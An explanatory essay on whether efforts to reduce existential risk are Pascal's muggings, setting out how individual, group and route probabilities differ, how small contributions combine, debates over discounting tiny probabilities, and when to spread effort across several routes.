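# Portfolios of medium-probability efforts to reduce existential risk

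## What is a medium-probability route, and how does it differ from one person's chance of success?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. According to a ministerial speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the most significant dangers today are ones humans have created: nuclear weapons and catastrophic climate change already, and perhaps advanced AI and synthetic biology. People who want to lower an existential risk have to choose a route, which is a whole line of effort such as a treaty, a technical research programme or a system for detecting asteroids.

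Some people hold that nobody needs to chase one-in-a-million chances of saving the world, because better routes exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and works on the safety of advanced AI, set out this position in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). For his argument, a medium-probability route is one whose overall chance of success is large enough to plan around. Writers on the subject have never agreed on a cut-off, but about 1 percent or more is a fair reading. A long shot has an overall chance far below that, whatever its payoff.

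People usually compare such efforts by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A rescue mission with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a mission certain to save 100. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes maximising expected value as the most prominent and best-defended theory of choice under uncertainty. It also describes the theory's best-known problem, which is that a large enough payoff can justify an action that will almost certainly fail.

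Pascal's wager is the oldest example. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a person should believe in God because the reward for belief, if God exists, is infinite and so outweighs any finite cost. He began with even odds that God exists, then noticed that the argument works with any probability above zero. One standard objection is that the same reasoning also supports not believing. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of a God of Atheism who hides from the world and tortures anyone who believes anyway.

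Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007 for a story in which a shabby stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside the universe to save an unimaginable number of lives. His later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains the technical problem. A common rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to specify it. Twenty extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million, and 332 reduce it by a factor of about a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros), which is enough to offset a promise to save a googol lives. But the stranger can as easily promise to save a googolplex lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. This makes the description only a few letters longer, so the number of lives promised grows far more than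 the probability shrinks, and the expected value favors paying.

People soon used the term more loosely. Yudkowsky complained in the same post that it had come to mean the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes appeal, even when the probability wasn't low, and that this made him regret inventing it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue, brings the puzzle closer to existential risk. Its mugger asks a descendant of Pascal how long the Earth can sustain human life. The descendant maximises expected utility, counts everyone's happiness equally and sets no upper limit on value. In debates about existential risk, people nearly always use "Pascal's mugging" loosely, to mean that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige a person to act.

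### Four probabilities

Whether the charge is fair depends on which probability is tiny. Suppose a route has a 10 percent chance of success and 10,000 people work on it. The average contribution per person is 10 percent divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. At least four different numbers are involved, and arguments about existential risk often switch between them.

| Probability | What has to happen | In the example |
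|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | The disaster occurs if nobody takes the route | 20 percent, say |
| Route's chance | The route, taken as a whole, is able to prevent it | 10 percent |
| Group's chance | One group's work turns the route from failure to success | 1 in 200, on average, for a group of 500 |
| Person's or dollar's chance | One more person or dollar does so | 1 in 100,000, on average, for a person |

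The chance of catastrophe gets the most public attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September on the alarm that followed when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. A high p(doom) makes a remedy more valuable if one exists, but it isn't evidence about whether one does. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of mitigation when estimating how much to spend. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP a year on mitigation could be justified, but only on assumptions about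 how well the mitigation works.

Calculating the reduction in risk also requires multiplying the two upper rows of the table. If the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of occurring and the route has an independent 10 percent chance of working, the route reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. Each of the 10,000 people then reduces it by 1 in 500,000 on average. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is each person's average contribution to the route's chance of success, which equals their contribution to the chance of survival only if the catastrophe is otherwise certain.

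The averages further down the table can differ greatly from what one person contributes. The post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures risk reduction in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and that each new arrival adds less than the one before. Under this model, one additional career averts 49 microdooms, compared with 10 in the running example if the catastrophe is otherwise certain, or 2 if its chance is 20 percent. Another model in the post assumes that a tenth of the people do nine tenths of the good. Applied to the running example, this would give 1,000 people a chance of about 9 in 100,000 each and the other 9,000 a chance of roughly 1 in 900,000 each. The post warns that its models are extremely naive.

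Other guesses are much lower. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* puts a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. It then supposes that a talented person who devotes a lifetime to a global catastrophic risk has a chance of averting it that is only 10 to 100 times smaller. Taken literally, that means between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Nobody has measured any of these figures, but in all of them one person's chance is small even when the route's chance is not.

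### Yudkowsky's claim

In his post, Yudkowsky rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs on practical grounds, because someone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a vast reward will almost certainly fail. He denies that existential risk forces anyone to rely on such odds. If something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he writes, there should be something else with a larger chance of an equally huge effect.

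The argument depends on the word "equally", because two routes with the same payoff can be compared by their probabilities alone. A route with a 10 percent chance is worth a thousand times as much as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, whether the payoff is eight billion lives or a civilisation spread over many galaxies. Enormous stakes therefore don't justify choosing the less likely route, because the more likely one has the same stakes.

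Yudkowsky supports the premise that a better route exists by pointing to the number of technologies that could decide humanity's future, among them AI, advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and the enhancement of human intelligence. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that people who live before machine intelligence takes off, when the whole later future depends on what they do, should expect to be surrounded by medium-sized opportunities to affect it. This expectation could turn out false, and neither post lists routes with estimated odds. In a comment elsewhere, Yudkowsky wrote that medium-probability efforts displace long shots only if money can move between them, and he conceded that donors to asteroid defence will not simply switch to AI. He also wrote that if no effort with decent odds exists, somebody ought to start one.

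Readers of the post pointed out that a ban on acting on tiny probabilities would also seem to forbid giving money or time to a large effort, since hardly anyone who does so raises its chance of success by as much as 1 in 10,000. One commenter gave the example of a $100 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The institute might reduce existential risk by a fair amount, but $100 would raise its chance of success only minutely. The commenter asked whether it was wrong to multiply that minute increase by the good at stake.

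Yudkowsky answered that it was not, and he added the answer to the end of his post. His objection applies to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability". A big effort that either succeeds or fails will inevitably gain only a sliver of probability from each added unit of work, and comparing those slivers is the right way to choose between two projects that both need money. The reasoning becomes Pascalian when the whole route has a tiny probability and its advocates use the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the effort should go elsewhere. (The commenter gave the $100.)

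All 10,000 people in the running example pass the test. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, far below the odds that Yudkowsky refuses to live by, but the route they share has a 10 percent chance. A lone inventor whose private scheme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the world fails the test, despite having the same personal odds. The cases differ because more people would help the shared route but might not help the inventor's scheme. If the scheme rests on a false theory, 10,000 more inventors working on that theory would add nothing.

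The test's result depends on what counts as a single route. Suppose the 10 percent route is a programme of 1,000 experiments, any one of which would be enough, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Together they have a chance of about 9.5 percent. By Yudkowsky's own number, a funder will reject every experiment if each counts as a route, but fund them all if the programme counts as one. His wording favours treating the whole programme as the route, but he gives no rule for drawing the boundary. Judging only the programme can also let a hopeless project within it get funded.

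### The numbers Yudkowsky gives

It is unclear from Yudkowsky's stated figures where medium probability begins. Besides the 1 in 10,000 in the post, he rejected 1 in 2,000 in an argument over a talk supporting MIRI's work, after a critic accused the speaker of Pascalian reasoning. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky promised to disown the speaker's argument if the speaker claimed no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance that Friendly AI, his term for AI designed to be safe, would save the world. He said he does not take up long-term projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoids dangers that unlikely.

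The talk multiplied four estimates: an 80 percent chance that advanced AI arrives, an 80 percent chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40 percent chance that humanity manages to put safeguards in place, and a 30 percent chance that current work is the reason it does. The product is 7.7 percent, which Yudkowsky gave as 7. He questioned several of the estimates but thought a 7 percent chance of a large benefit was a reasonable cause for sane people to act, and compared it to founding an internet startup.

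The four probabilities in the table follow that chain. The two factors of 80 percent give the chance of catastrophe, the 40 percent applies to the route, and the 30 percent applies to the people already working on it. The critic disputed the 30 percent. For a donor to MIRI, he argued, it would have to be the probability that humanity survives if MIRI gets its funding and dies if it does not, and he thought nobody could be that confident in one organisation. Yudkowsky had called the 30 percent arguably too low, because any later success would probably owe something to MIRI. The critic's argument is stronger, because an organisation can contribute to a success that would have happened without it, and only the difference it made counts towards the group's chance.

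In a discussion of asteroids under the 2013 post, Yudkowsky says he is usually content to drop a one-time probability of 0.1 percent from his calculations. He considers 10 percent much too high to drop from a major strategic calculation, but would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If an asteroid had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on AI and raise the alarm about the asteroid on the side.

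These numbers seem inconsistent, since he accepts 7 percent as a reason to act but hesitates at 10. This is partly because they measure different things. The 7 percent is a chance of making the difference, the asteroid's 10 percent is the chance that a disaster occurs, and the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a life's plan pays off. Even on a generous reading, he doesn't explain how to treat chances between 0.1 percent and 7 percent, a range that includes the 1 percent where a working definition might start. The post also warns against talking a probability down to escape a duty, which Yudkowsky suspects the physicist Enrico Fermi was doing when he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". A precise cut-off would make this easier, because people could argue their estimates down to just below it.

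### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high chance of catastrophe does not answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, though it is the most common reply. He asks the reader to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the reader's wallet. The reader thinks there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, but the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the reader objects that this sounds like a mugging, the stranger answers that it cannot be one, because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

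That answer is unconvincing because 50 percent is the chance of catastrophe, and the owner of the wallet should care about the chance that handing it over changes the result. Thornley concludes that anyone defending work on AI safety has to show that the person doing it has a high enough chance of averting disaster. He thinks this can be shown, because the situation is still open and most readers are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI laboratory.

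He gives no figure and says only that the chance is far higher than 1 in a bajillion, which could still be very small. A short chain of acquaintances is also better evidence of access than of influence. If a message had a 1 in 10 chance of persuading each of four people in turn, the chance of persuading all four would be 1 in 10,000, and the last person would still have to do something that worked.

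A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to Thornley's post that people who cite a high p(doom) are mostly arguing about what governments should do, and assume that governments could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for the world or the US government. The equivalent assumption for an individual is that a high p(doom) gives that person a high chance of averting doom, which he considers much too doubtful to leave unstated.

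Another commenter accepted the post's argument but thought it left out a second defence. In a changed version of the alley story, a huge number of separate actions would together be certain to send everyone to heaven. Somebody who refuses each action because its own chance is tiny will refuse them all, and everyone goes to hell, so the worry about mugging is clearly mistaken in that case. The commenter compared this to 10,000 altruists, who would want to live in a world where they jointly reduce the risk from AI. In the running example, 10,000 people who each ignored a chance of 1 in 100,000 would together give up a 10 percent chance of success. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging* raises the same problem for any fixed threshold, under which one person could have to refuse a project that a group of a hundred should go ahead with.

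Thornley's stranger fails Yudkowsky's test as well, since the whole route from wallet to heaven has a 1 in a bajillion chance, and collecting more wallets for the same liar would not improve it. The coin story therefore refutes the appeal to p(doom) but not the claim about medium-probability routes. Yudkowsky and Thornley disagree only about cases like the running example, where the route's chance is good and each person's is small. Such a person's reasoning is not Pascalian by Yudkowsky's test, but on Thornley's wording the person must still ask whether 1 in 100,000 is high enough.

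A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, raised a complication that both men's arguments should account for. Work on AI safety has some chance of making a catastrophe more likely, and people in the field disagree about which projects do so. Thornley accepted the point. A person's contribution is therefore their chance of averting disaster minus their chance of causing it. Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting disaster and a 0.4 in 100,000 chance of causing it contributes 0.6 in 100,000. If the chance of causing disaster is larger, the contribution is negative, and adding more such people makes matters worse.

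People who accept the same estimate can still disagree about whether to act on it. In a separate exchange on that forum, one participant put an individual's effect on AI risk at about 50 in a million or less, so spending a career on it seemed Pascalian to him. Another answered that people would not call a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning Pascalian if its expected return were positive. The first replied that his limit depends on how much he has to stake. He accepts the low odds of voting because it takes only an hour, and he would work on nuclear policy as one activity among many, but he would not give it his whole career.

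## How do many small contributions add up to a serious chance?

Ten thousand people who each add about 1 in 100,000 to a route's chance of success can together give it a 10 percent chance. They can make separate attempts, any one of which would be enough, or work on a joint effort that succeeds only if enough of them contribute.

### Separate attempts

Suppose n projects each have a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For twenty projects with a 5 percent chance each, the chance that all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 percent.

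Adding up 20 chances of 5 percent gives 100 percent. This is too high because there is a 26 percent chance that two or more projects succeed, and addition counts those cases more than once. When the chances are tiny, such overlaps are so rare that simple addition works. A hundred independent projects with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each have a combined chance of almost exactly 1 in 1,000. With larger chances, each new project adds less than the one before, since an earlier one may already have succeeded. The first project at 5 percent adds 5 percentage points and the twentieth adds 1.9. Reaching a 90 percent chance would take 45 such projects.

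The formula applies only if one success is enough, as when 20 teams search for a vaccine against the same virus. It doesn't apply to 20 laboratories that store the virus, because a leak from any of them could start a pandemic. If each laboratory has a 95 percent chance of containing the virus, the chance that all 20 do is only 36 percent.

### Correlation

The formula also assumes that the projects are independent, and projects with the same goal rarely are. Suppose 20 projects all rely on a theory that has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, in which case they all fail. If the theory is right, each project has an independent 10 percent chance of success. Each project's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is half of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 44 percent, instead of the 64 percent it would be if the projects were fully independent.

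Adding more correlated projects would not help much. Forty-five independent projects have a 90 percent chance of at least one success, but 45 correlated ones have a chance just under 50 percent, and no number of them can exceed that limit. With 20 projects, the expected number of successes is one whether or not they are correlated. Correlation makes successes cluster, so the group tends to produce either several when only one is needed, or none.

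Each project has a 5 percent chance of success whether the projects are independent or correlated, so a funder who looked at them one at a time would see no difference until some had failed. If the projects are independent, a twenty-first still has a 5 percent chance after 20 failures. But if they all rely on the same theory, 20 failures raise the chance that the theory is wrong from 50 percent to 89 percent, which leaves a twenty-first project that relies on it with a chance of about 1 percent.

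Correlation between projects can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If exactly one of 20 keys opens a lock, each key has a 5 percent chance, but someone who tries all of them is certain to open it. Projects that rely on rival theories are a little like the keys, because evidence against one theory is often evidence for another.

Election forecasts show how much correlation can matter. A candidate who does better than expected in one American state will probably do so in similar states too. Chernov and co-authors modelled the 2024 presidential election and found that ignoring these correlations can bias a candidate's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They could estimate the correlations from polls, economic data and market prices. People who work on existential risk have no comparable data, so they have to guess how far their projects share the same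 weaknesses.

### Joint efforts with a threshold

In a joint effort, no single contribution is enough. Suppose a campaign for a treaty succeeds if at least 5,000 people join, and an organiser thinks the number of other people who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999. One more person changes the result only if exactly 4,999 others join, a chance of 1 in 10,000. A group of 500 changes the result if between 4,500 and 4,999 others join, a chance of 5 percent, which is exactly 500 times the chance for one person.

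Small contributions add up because nobody knows how many others will join. If the organiser knew that 3,000 others would join, one or even 500 more people would have no chance of changing the result, but 2,000 more would be certain to change it.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in elections. A vote decides a simple majority election only if the other votes are tied. In an American presidential election, the winner must also need the voter's state for an electoral college majority. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that both conditions would hold, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. On average, an American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about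 1 in 10 million.

Estimates for 2016 were higher. The highest chance Gelman (2016) gave was 1 in a million. He gave 1 in 2 million for Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, 1 in 3 million for Michigan and Florida, and almost zero for states such as Maryland and Wyoming.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, has found a minimum for the chance of a tie in a single-stage election. He assumes only that the probability of each possible vote share rises to a single peak and then falls. Unless the peak is at an exact tie, it falls where one candidate wins, and every result where the other candidate wins is no more likely than a tie. With n other voters, there are n/2 such results, and their chances add up to at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 2u/n. With 10 million other voters, that minimum is 1 in 25 million if the underdog has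 a 20 percent chance of winning, and 1 in 10 million if the race is even.

In his blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), Andrew Gelman pointed out that a voter's chance of deciding an election can be lower than 1/n in some places. He expected 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in the next presidential election, but the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million because the underdog has almost no chance. One commenter objected that a voter's chance drops to zero if foreign agents have already fixed the voting machines. A treaty campaign can fail in the same way, since more supporters add nothing if the governments concerned have already decided to refuse.

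Another commenter recalled Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, which Al Franken won by 312 votes out of about 2.8 million after a long recount. No single ballot decided the race, but Franken would have lost if 313 of his voters had stayed at home.

A chance of about 1 in n can be worth taking because the stakes also grow with n. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 10 million citizens, a 1 in 10 million chance of electing that candidate has an expected value of $100. Ord concludes that voting is roughly worthwhile when the candidate's value to the average citizen exceeds the voter's cost of voting. Zach Barnett sets stricter conditions in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. The average benefit must be at least twice the cost, and the chance of deciding the election must be at least 1 in the number of citizens. Liron and Enoch (2023) reply in *The Case for Voting to Change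 the Outcomes* that Barnett's case is weaker than it may seem. These calculations must also account for voters who misjudge the candidates. If a voter has a 60 percent chance of picking the better candidate and a 40 percent chance of picking the worse, the expected value falls to a fifth.

Some contributions are certain to help but too small for anyone to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined 10,000 thirsty, wounded men in a desert and 10,000 altruists with a pint of water each. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which he cannot feel, but all the pints together give every man a full pint. Parfit held that even if an act benefits nobody on its own, it can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

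An existential catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a tiny contribution to preventing one is usually a tiny chance of making the difference. Parfit treated voting this way, weighing a very small chance of changing the result against the millions of people the result would affect.

### Cut-offs for one person and for a group

Some people refuse to act on any chance below a fixed cut-off. Robert Wiblin argued in his 2012 post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* that under such a rule, a person acting alone should refuse the same work that a group should do. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million. A person with a 1 in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe must refuse to try, but a group of 100 such people has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 and should go ahead. Each member does the same work as the lone person, at the same odds and for the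 same payoff.

Wiblin also asked where, between voting and work on existential risk, people should stop trusting expected value. He could see no such point. The probabilities get smaller and the payoffs larger, but the probabilities stay well above zero and the payoffs stay finite.

Extending the argument from one person to 100 assumes that their chances of success add up. They do if the 100 people make independent attempts or contribute towards a threshold whose location is uncertain, but not if they all depend on the same unlikely event, as people who pay Pascal's mugger do. A minimum probability applied to the group's chance of success could therefore permit campaigning and still rule out paying the mugger.

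People routinely guard against very unlikely accidents. Gregory Lewis gives examples from aviation in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than 1 in a million flights. Airlines still fit more than one engine, train pilots in simulators and have them plan for an engine failure before every flight. A pilot who skipped the plan would almost certainly land safely. Astronomers also search for asteroids big enough to wipe out the planet's population, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

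Lewis also shows how an ordinary risk can look negligible if people divide it finely enough. He roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a 1 in 5 chance of at least one injury. Lewis suggests that a risk is worth considering if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up gives a probability of at least 1 in a million.

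These examples show that people don't in practice dismiss a chance of 1 in a million. They are weaker evidence about careers, because a career takes decades rather than the few minutes a pilot spends on a plan. Airlines also know their odds from millions of flights, while the odds for existential risk are mostly guesses. Lewis accepts that society may overspend on some precautions. He argues that this would be a mistake because the expected benefits don't cover the costs, so no special rule against small probabilities is needed.

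Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. One of his cases is the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles the prize with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value would pay everything they own to play, and would probably win a few dollars.

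He doesn't name a universal cut-off and considers it "subjective within reason", according to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a post about the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work. The post also mentions two older proposals. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that is the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, a risk most people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. A person with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe could act on it under Condorcet's cut-off but not under Buffon's. Both cut-offs would rule out voting to change a presidential election, on any of the estimates above.

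Monton can explain why people should look before they cross the road. He judges one person's similar choices together and doesn't discount them if their total probability is high enough. But this doesn't help with Wiblin's group of 100, because different people make those choices.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers what happens when everyone in a group discounts tiny probabilities. In her example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a small cost and a tiny chance of working. Suppose there are a million, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance. If all the operators try, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. But 1 in 200,000 is below even Condorcet's cut-off, so if the operators all follow it, none of them tries, and the asteroid almost certainly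 hits.

To avoid this, Kosonen argues, people who discount small probabilities must consider whether the whole group has a large enough chance. She applies the test to AI by assuming a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from AI in the next century and supposing that $1 billion of safety work would cut that risk by a hundredth. The reduction would then be 1 in 100,000, which she calls a conservative estimate and which is too low for Buffon's cut-off. If the risk were 5 percent, which she gives as the median expert estimate, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000 and would pass both cut-offs.

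Kosonen concludes that if people may count the group's chance, discounting gives them no reason to ignore existential risk. If they may not, discounting leads to disasters like the one in the asteroid case, which is a reason to reject it. She admits that counting the group's chance also has problems. It is unclear who belongs to the group, and nobody knows how many other people face similar choices. An operator's decision to fire at the asteroid would also depend on whether strangers far away had the same choice.

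A commenter on the summary asked why a utilitarian should care about the group's chance at all, since each person can choose only among their own options. This is a good objection, because the group's chance can be high even when one more person adds nothing, for instance when enough people have already joined to pass the threshold. A high group chance shows that the work isn't hopeless, but each person still needs to know their marginal contribution, which is the change in the route's chance caused by one more person. Someone who maximises expected value can use that number directly, however small it is. Only people who discount small probabilities need the group's chance, because their rule could otherwise lead them to dismiss their own contribution.

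Cut-offs can also fail because people can describe the same risk more or less precisely. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 falls below any plausible cut-off, but so does every other disaster described specifically enough. To fix this, Pruss (2022) proposes counting any value above an upper limit as equal to that limit, and any value below a lower limit as equal to the lower limit. Kosonen considers a similar rule that ignores the very best and very worst outcomes. She argues that it would not ignore extinction, because better and worse futures are both likely enough to keep extinction out of the extremes. Someone who followed her version could still count a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of extinction.

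Rethink Priorities defends rounding down for a different reason. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for very unlikely outcomes. This is a good reason to ignore the mugger but a weaker reason to ignore a share in a larger effort, because the estimate of the average share is as reliable as the estimate of the whole route's chance.

### People who want their own work to matter

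Someone can accept this arithmetic and still dislike the thought of working for decades and almost certainly making no difference. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value. But her gift has perhaps a 1 in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it, while giving to a health charity would probably do some good.

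Many people in Evie's position prefer the health charity because, they say, they are averse to risk. Greaves and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. If Evie were averse to risk in how the world turns out, she might instead give more to preventing catastrophes.

They also show that a group's outcome can be worse when its members are averse to risk in the difference they each make. In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives but also does some harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky option saves either four lives or none, with equal chances. If both take the risky option, it is certain that exactly one of them will succeed. The table gives the total good they do, measured in lives.

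| | Renzo plays safe | Renzo takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rio plays safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Rio takes the risk | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

The risky option has an expected value of 2 lives for each of them, and the safe option is worth 1.5, but someone averse enough to the risk of saving nobody will still choose the safe one. For example, if Rio and Renzo value their own contributions by the square root of the good they do, the safe option scores 1.22 and the risky option scores 1. Both then choose the safe option and do 3 lives' worth of good, when they could have saved 4 for certain. Neither has a false belief about the options or about the other person, so Greaves and colleagues blame the preference itself.

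The same preference can lead a person acting alone to choose what is worse for the world. Suppose that without help the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option adds 10 either way, so the world is equally likely to be worth 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, so the world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 22. The second option is better for the world, because both options give the same chance of 10 but the other outcome is 22 instead of 20. A person who is averse to risk in how much difference they make may choose the first, because it is certain to add 10.

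Risky projects are rarely as perfectly opposed as Rio and Renzo's, but many independent ones would have nearly the same effect. If 100 people all played safe, they would save 150 lives. If they all took independent risks, they would save 200 on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of saving fewer than 150. Correlation can remove this protection. If the 100 risky projects all succeeded or failed together, the group would have an even chance of saving 400 lives or none.

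In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that when decisions belong to a larger series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument applies better to small donations than to careers, because a person can make hundreds of donations but will have only a few careers. Someone whose career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe cannot expect luck to even out within one lifetime, because that would take a very large number of people whose chances are largely independent.

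Rio and Renzo could avoid the worse outcome if they were averse to risk in the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues mention this solution but ask why the group should include only those two people and not everyone. If it includes everyone, the preference comes close to simply wanting the world to go well.

There is a reasonable case for wanting one's own work to matter. A person may want a meaningful life as well as a better world, and Monton argues that it isn't rational for an altruist to make a sacrifice that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues agree that a desire for meaning could explain this preference, and they don't claim that acting on it is always wrong. They object to people who expect to find meaning in helping others and then choose the option that helps less. This criticism is fair when someone claims to be purely altruistic, but not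 when someone openly wants both meaning and a better world and accepts that others may be somewhat worse off as a result.

Such a person might also find meaning in being part of a group that succeeds. In the running example, each of the 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of that.

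## When is it better to spread effort over several routes than to back the best one?

Investors spread their money because they dislike large losses. If someone puts $100,000 into a share that is equally likely to triple or become worthless, the average result is $150,000, but most people would accept a lower average in exchange for a narrower range of results. Someone who only wants to prevent an existential catastrophe has no such reason to spread effort. The only two outcomes are catastrophe and survival, so the best plan is the one that makes survival most likely, however many routes it includes.

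If the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, disliking risk is no extra reason to spread effort over several routes. A cautious person may pay more for protection than a bold one, but both should choose the plan with the highest chance of survival. Lara Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that people who avoid risk can have good reason to divide their money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. That reason applies only when outcomes come in degrees, as when charities save different numbers of lives.

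James Snowden argues that risk aversion does not justify splitting donations, even when outcomes come in degrees. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), he argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when others bear the consequences. In simple cases this means giving to only one charity. He had reached the same conclusion about one-off gifts in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences ...* (2015). He accepts that real donors can have reasons to split their gifts, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

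*Philanthropic diversification*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a small donor should normally pick one recipient. If the first dollar does the most good at a certain charity, the second dollar probably does too, and so on until the money runs out. Suppose $1,000 would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 in a billion at one organisation and by 4 in a billion at another. A donor who gives half to each lowers it by only 4.5 in a billion. Splitting the money makes the donor more likely to have supported something that worked, even though it reduces the overall chance of success.

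Most people split their gifts anyway. Clair Null asked 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions, even when some attracted more matching money than others, and so gave up matching funds worth 25 percent of their gifts. Null attributes two thirds of the splitting donors' choices to "warm glow", the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest to risk aversion. Neither motive is a reason to think splitting does more good.

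### The equal-marginal rule

The argument for giving to one recipient assumes that each dollar does as much good as the one before. This is nearly true of a small gift but often false of a large one, because a sensible organisation pays for its best projects first. *Philanthropic diversification* also points out that many small donors choosing the same charity can have the same effect as one large donor.

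People and money should move from routes where one more person or dollar adds less to routes where it adds more, until an extra one would add the same on every route still in use. If even the first person or dollar on a route would add less than that, the route should get none. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages charitable giving, describes how donors could follow this rule without a central plan. If everybody gave to the charity that did the most good, they would fill the funding gap of one anti-parasite charity, then turn to the Against Malaria Foundation, then to another charity that treats worms.

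Suppose that either a treaty or a research programme would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, that they succeed or fail independently, and that there are 2,000 people to assign between them. An effort with x people has a success probability of 0.30·x/(x + 1000), which rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 30 percent.

| People on the treaty | People on research | Chance that at least one succeeds |
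|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 20 percent |
| 1,750 | 250 | 23.9 percent |
| 1,500 | 500 | 26.2 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 27.75 percent |

If all 2,000 people work on the treaty, its chance of success is 0.30 × 2,000/3,000, or 20 percent. If 1,000 work on the treaty and 1,000 on the research programme, each has a 15 percent chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85², or 27.75 percent.

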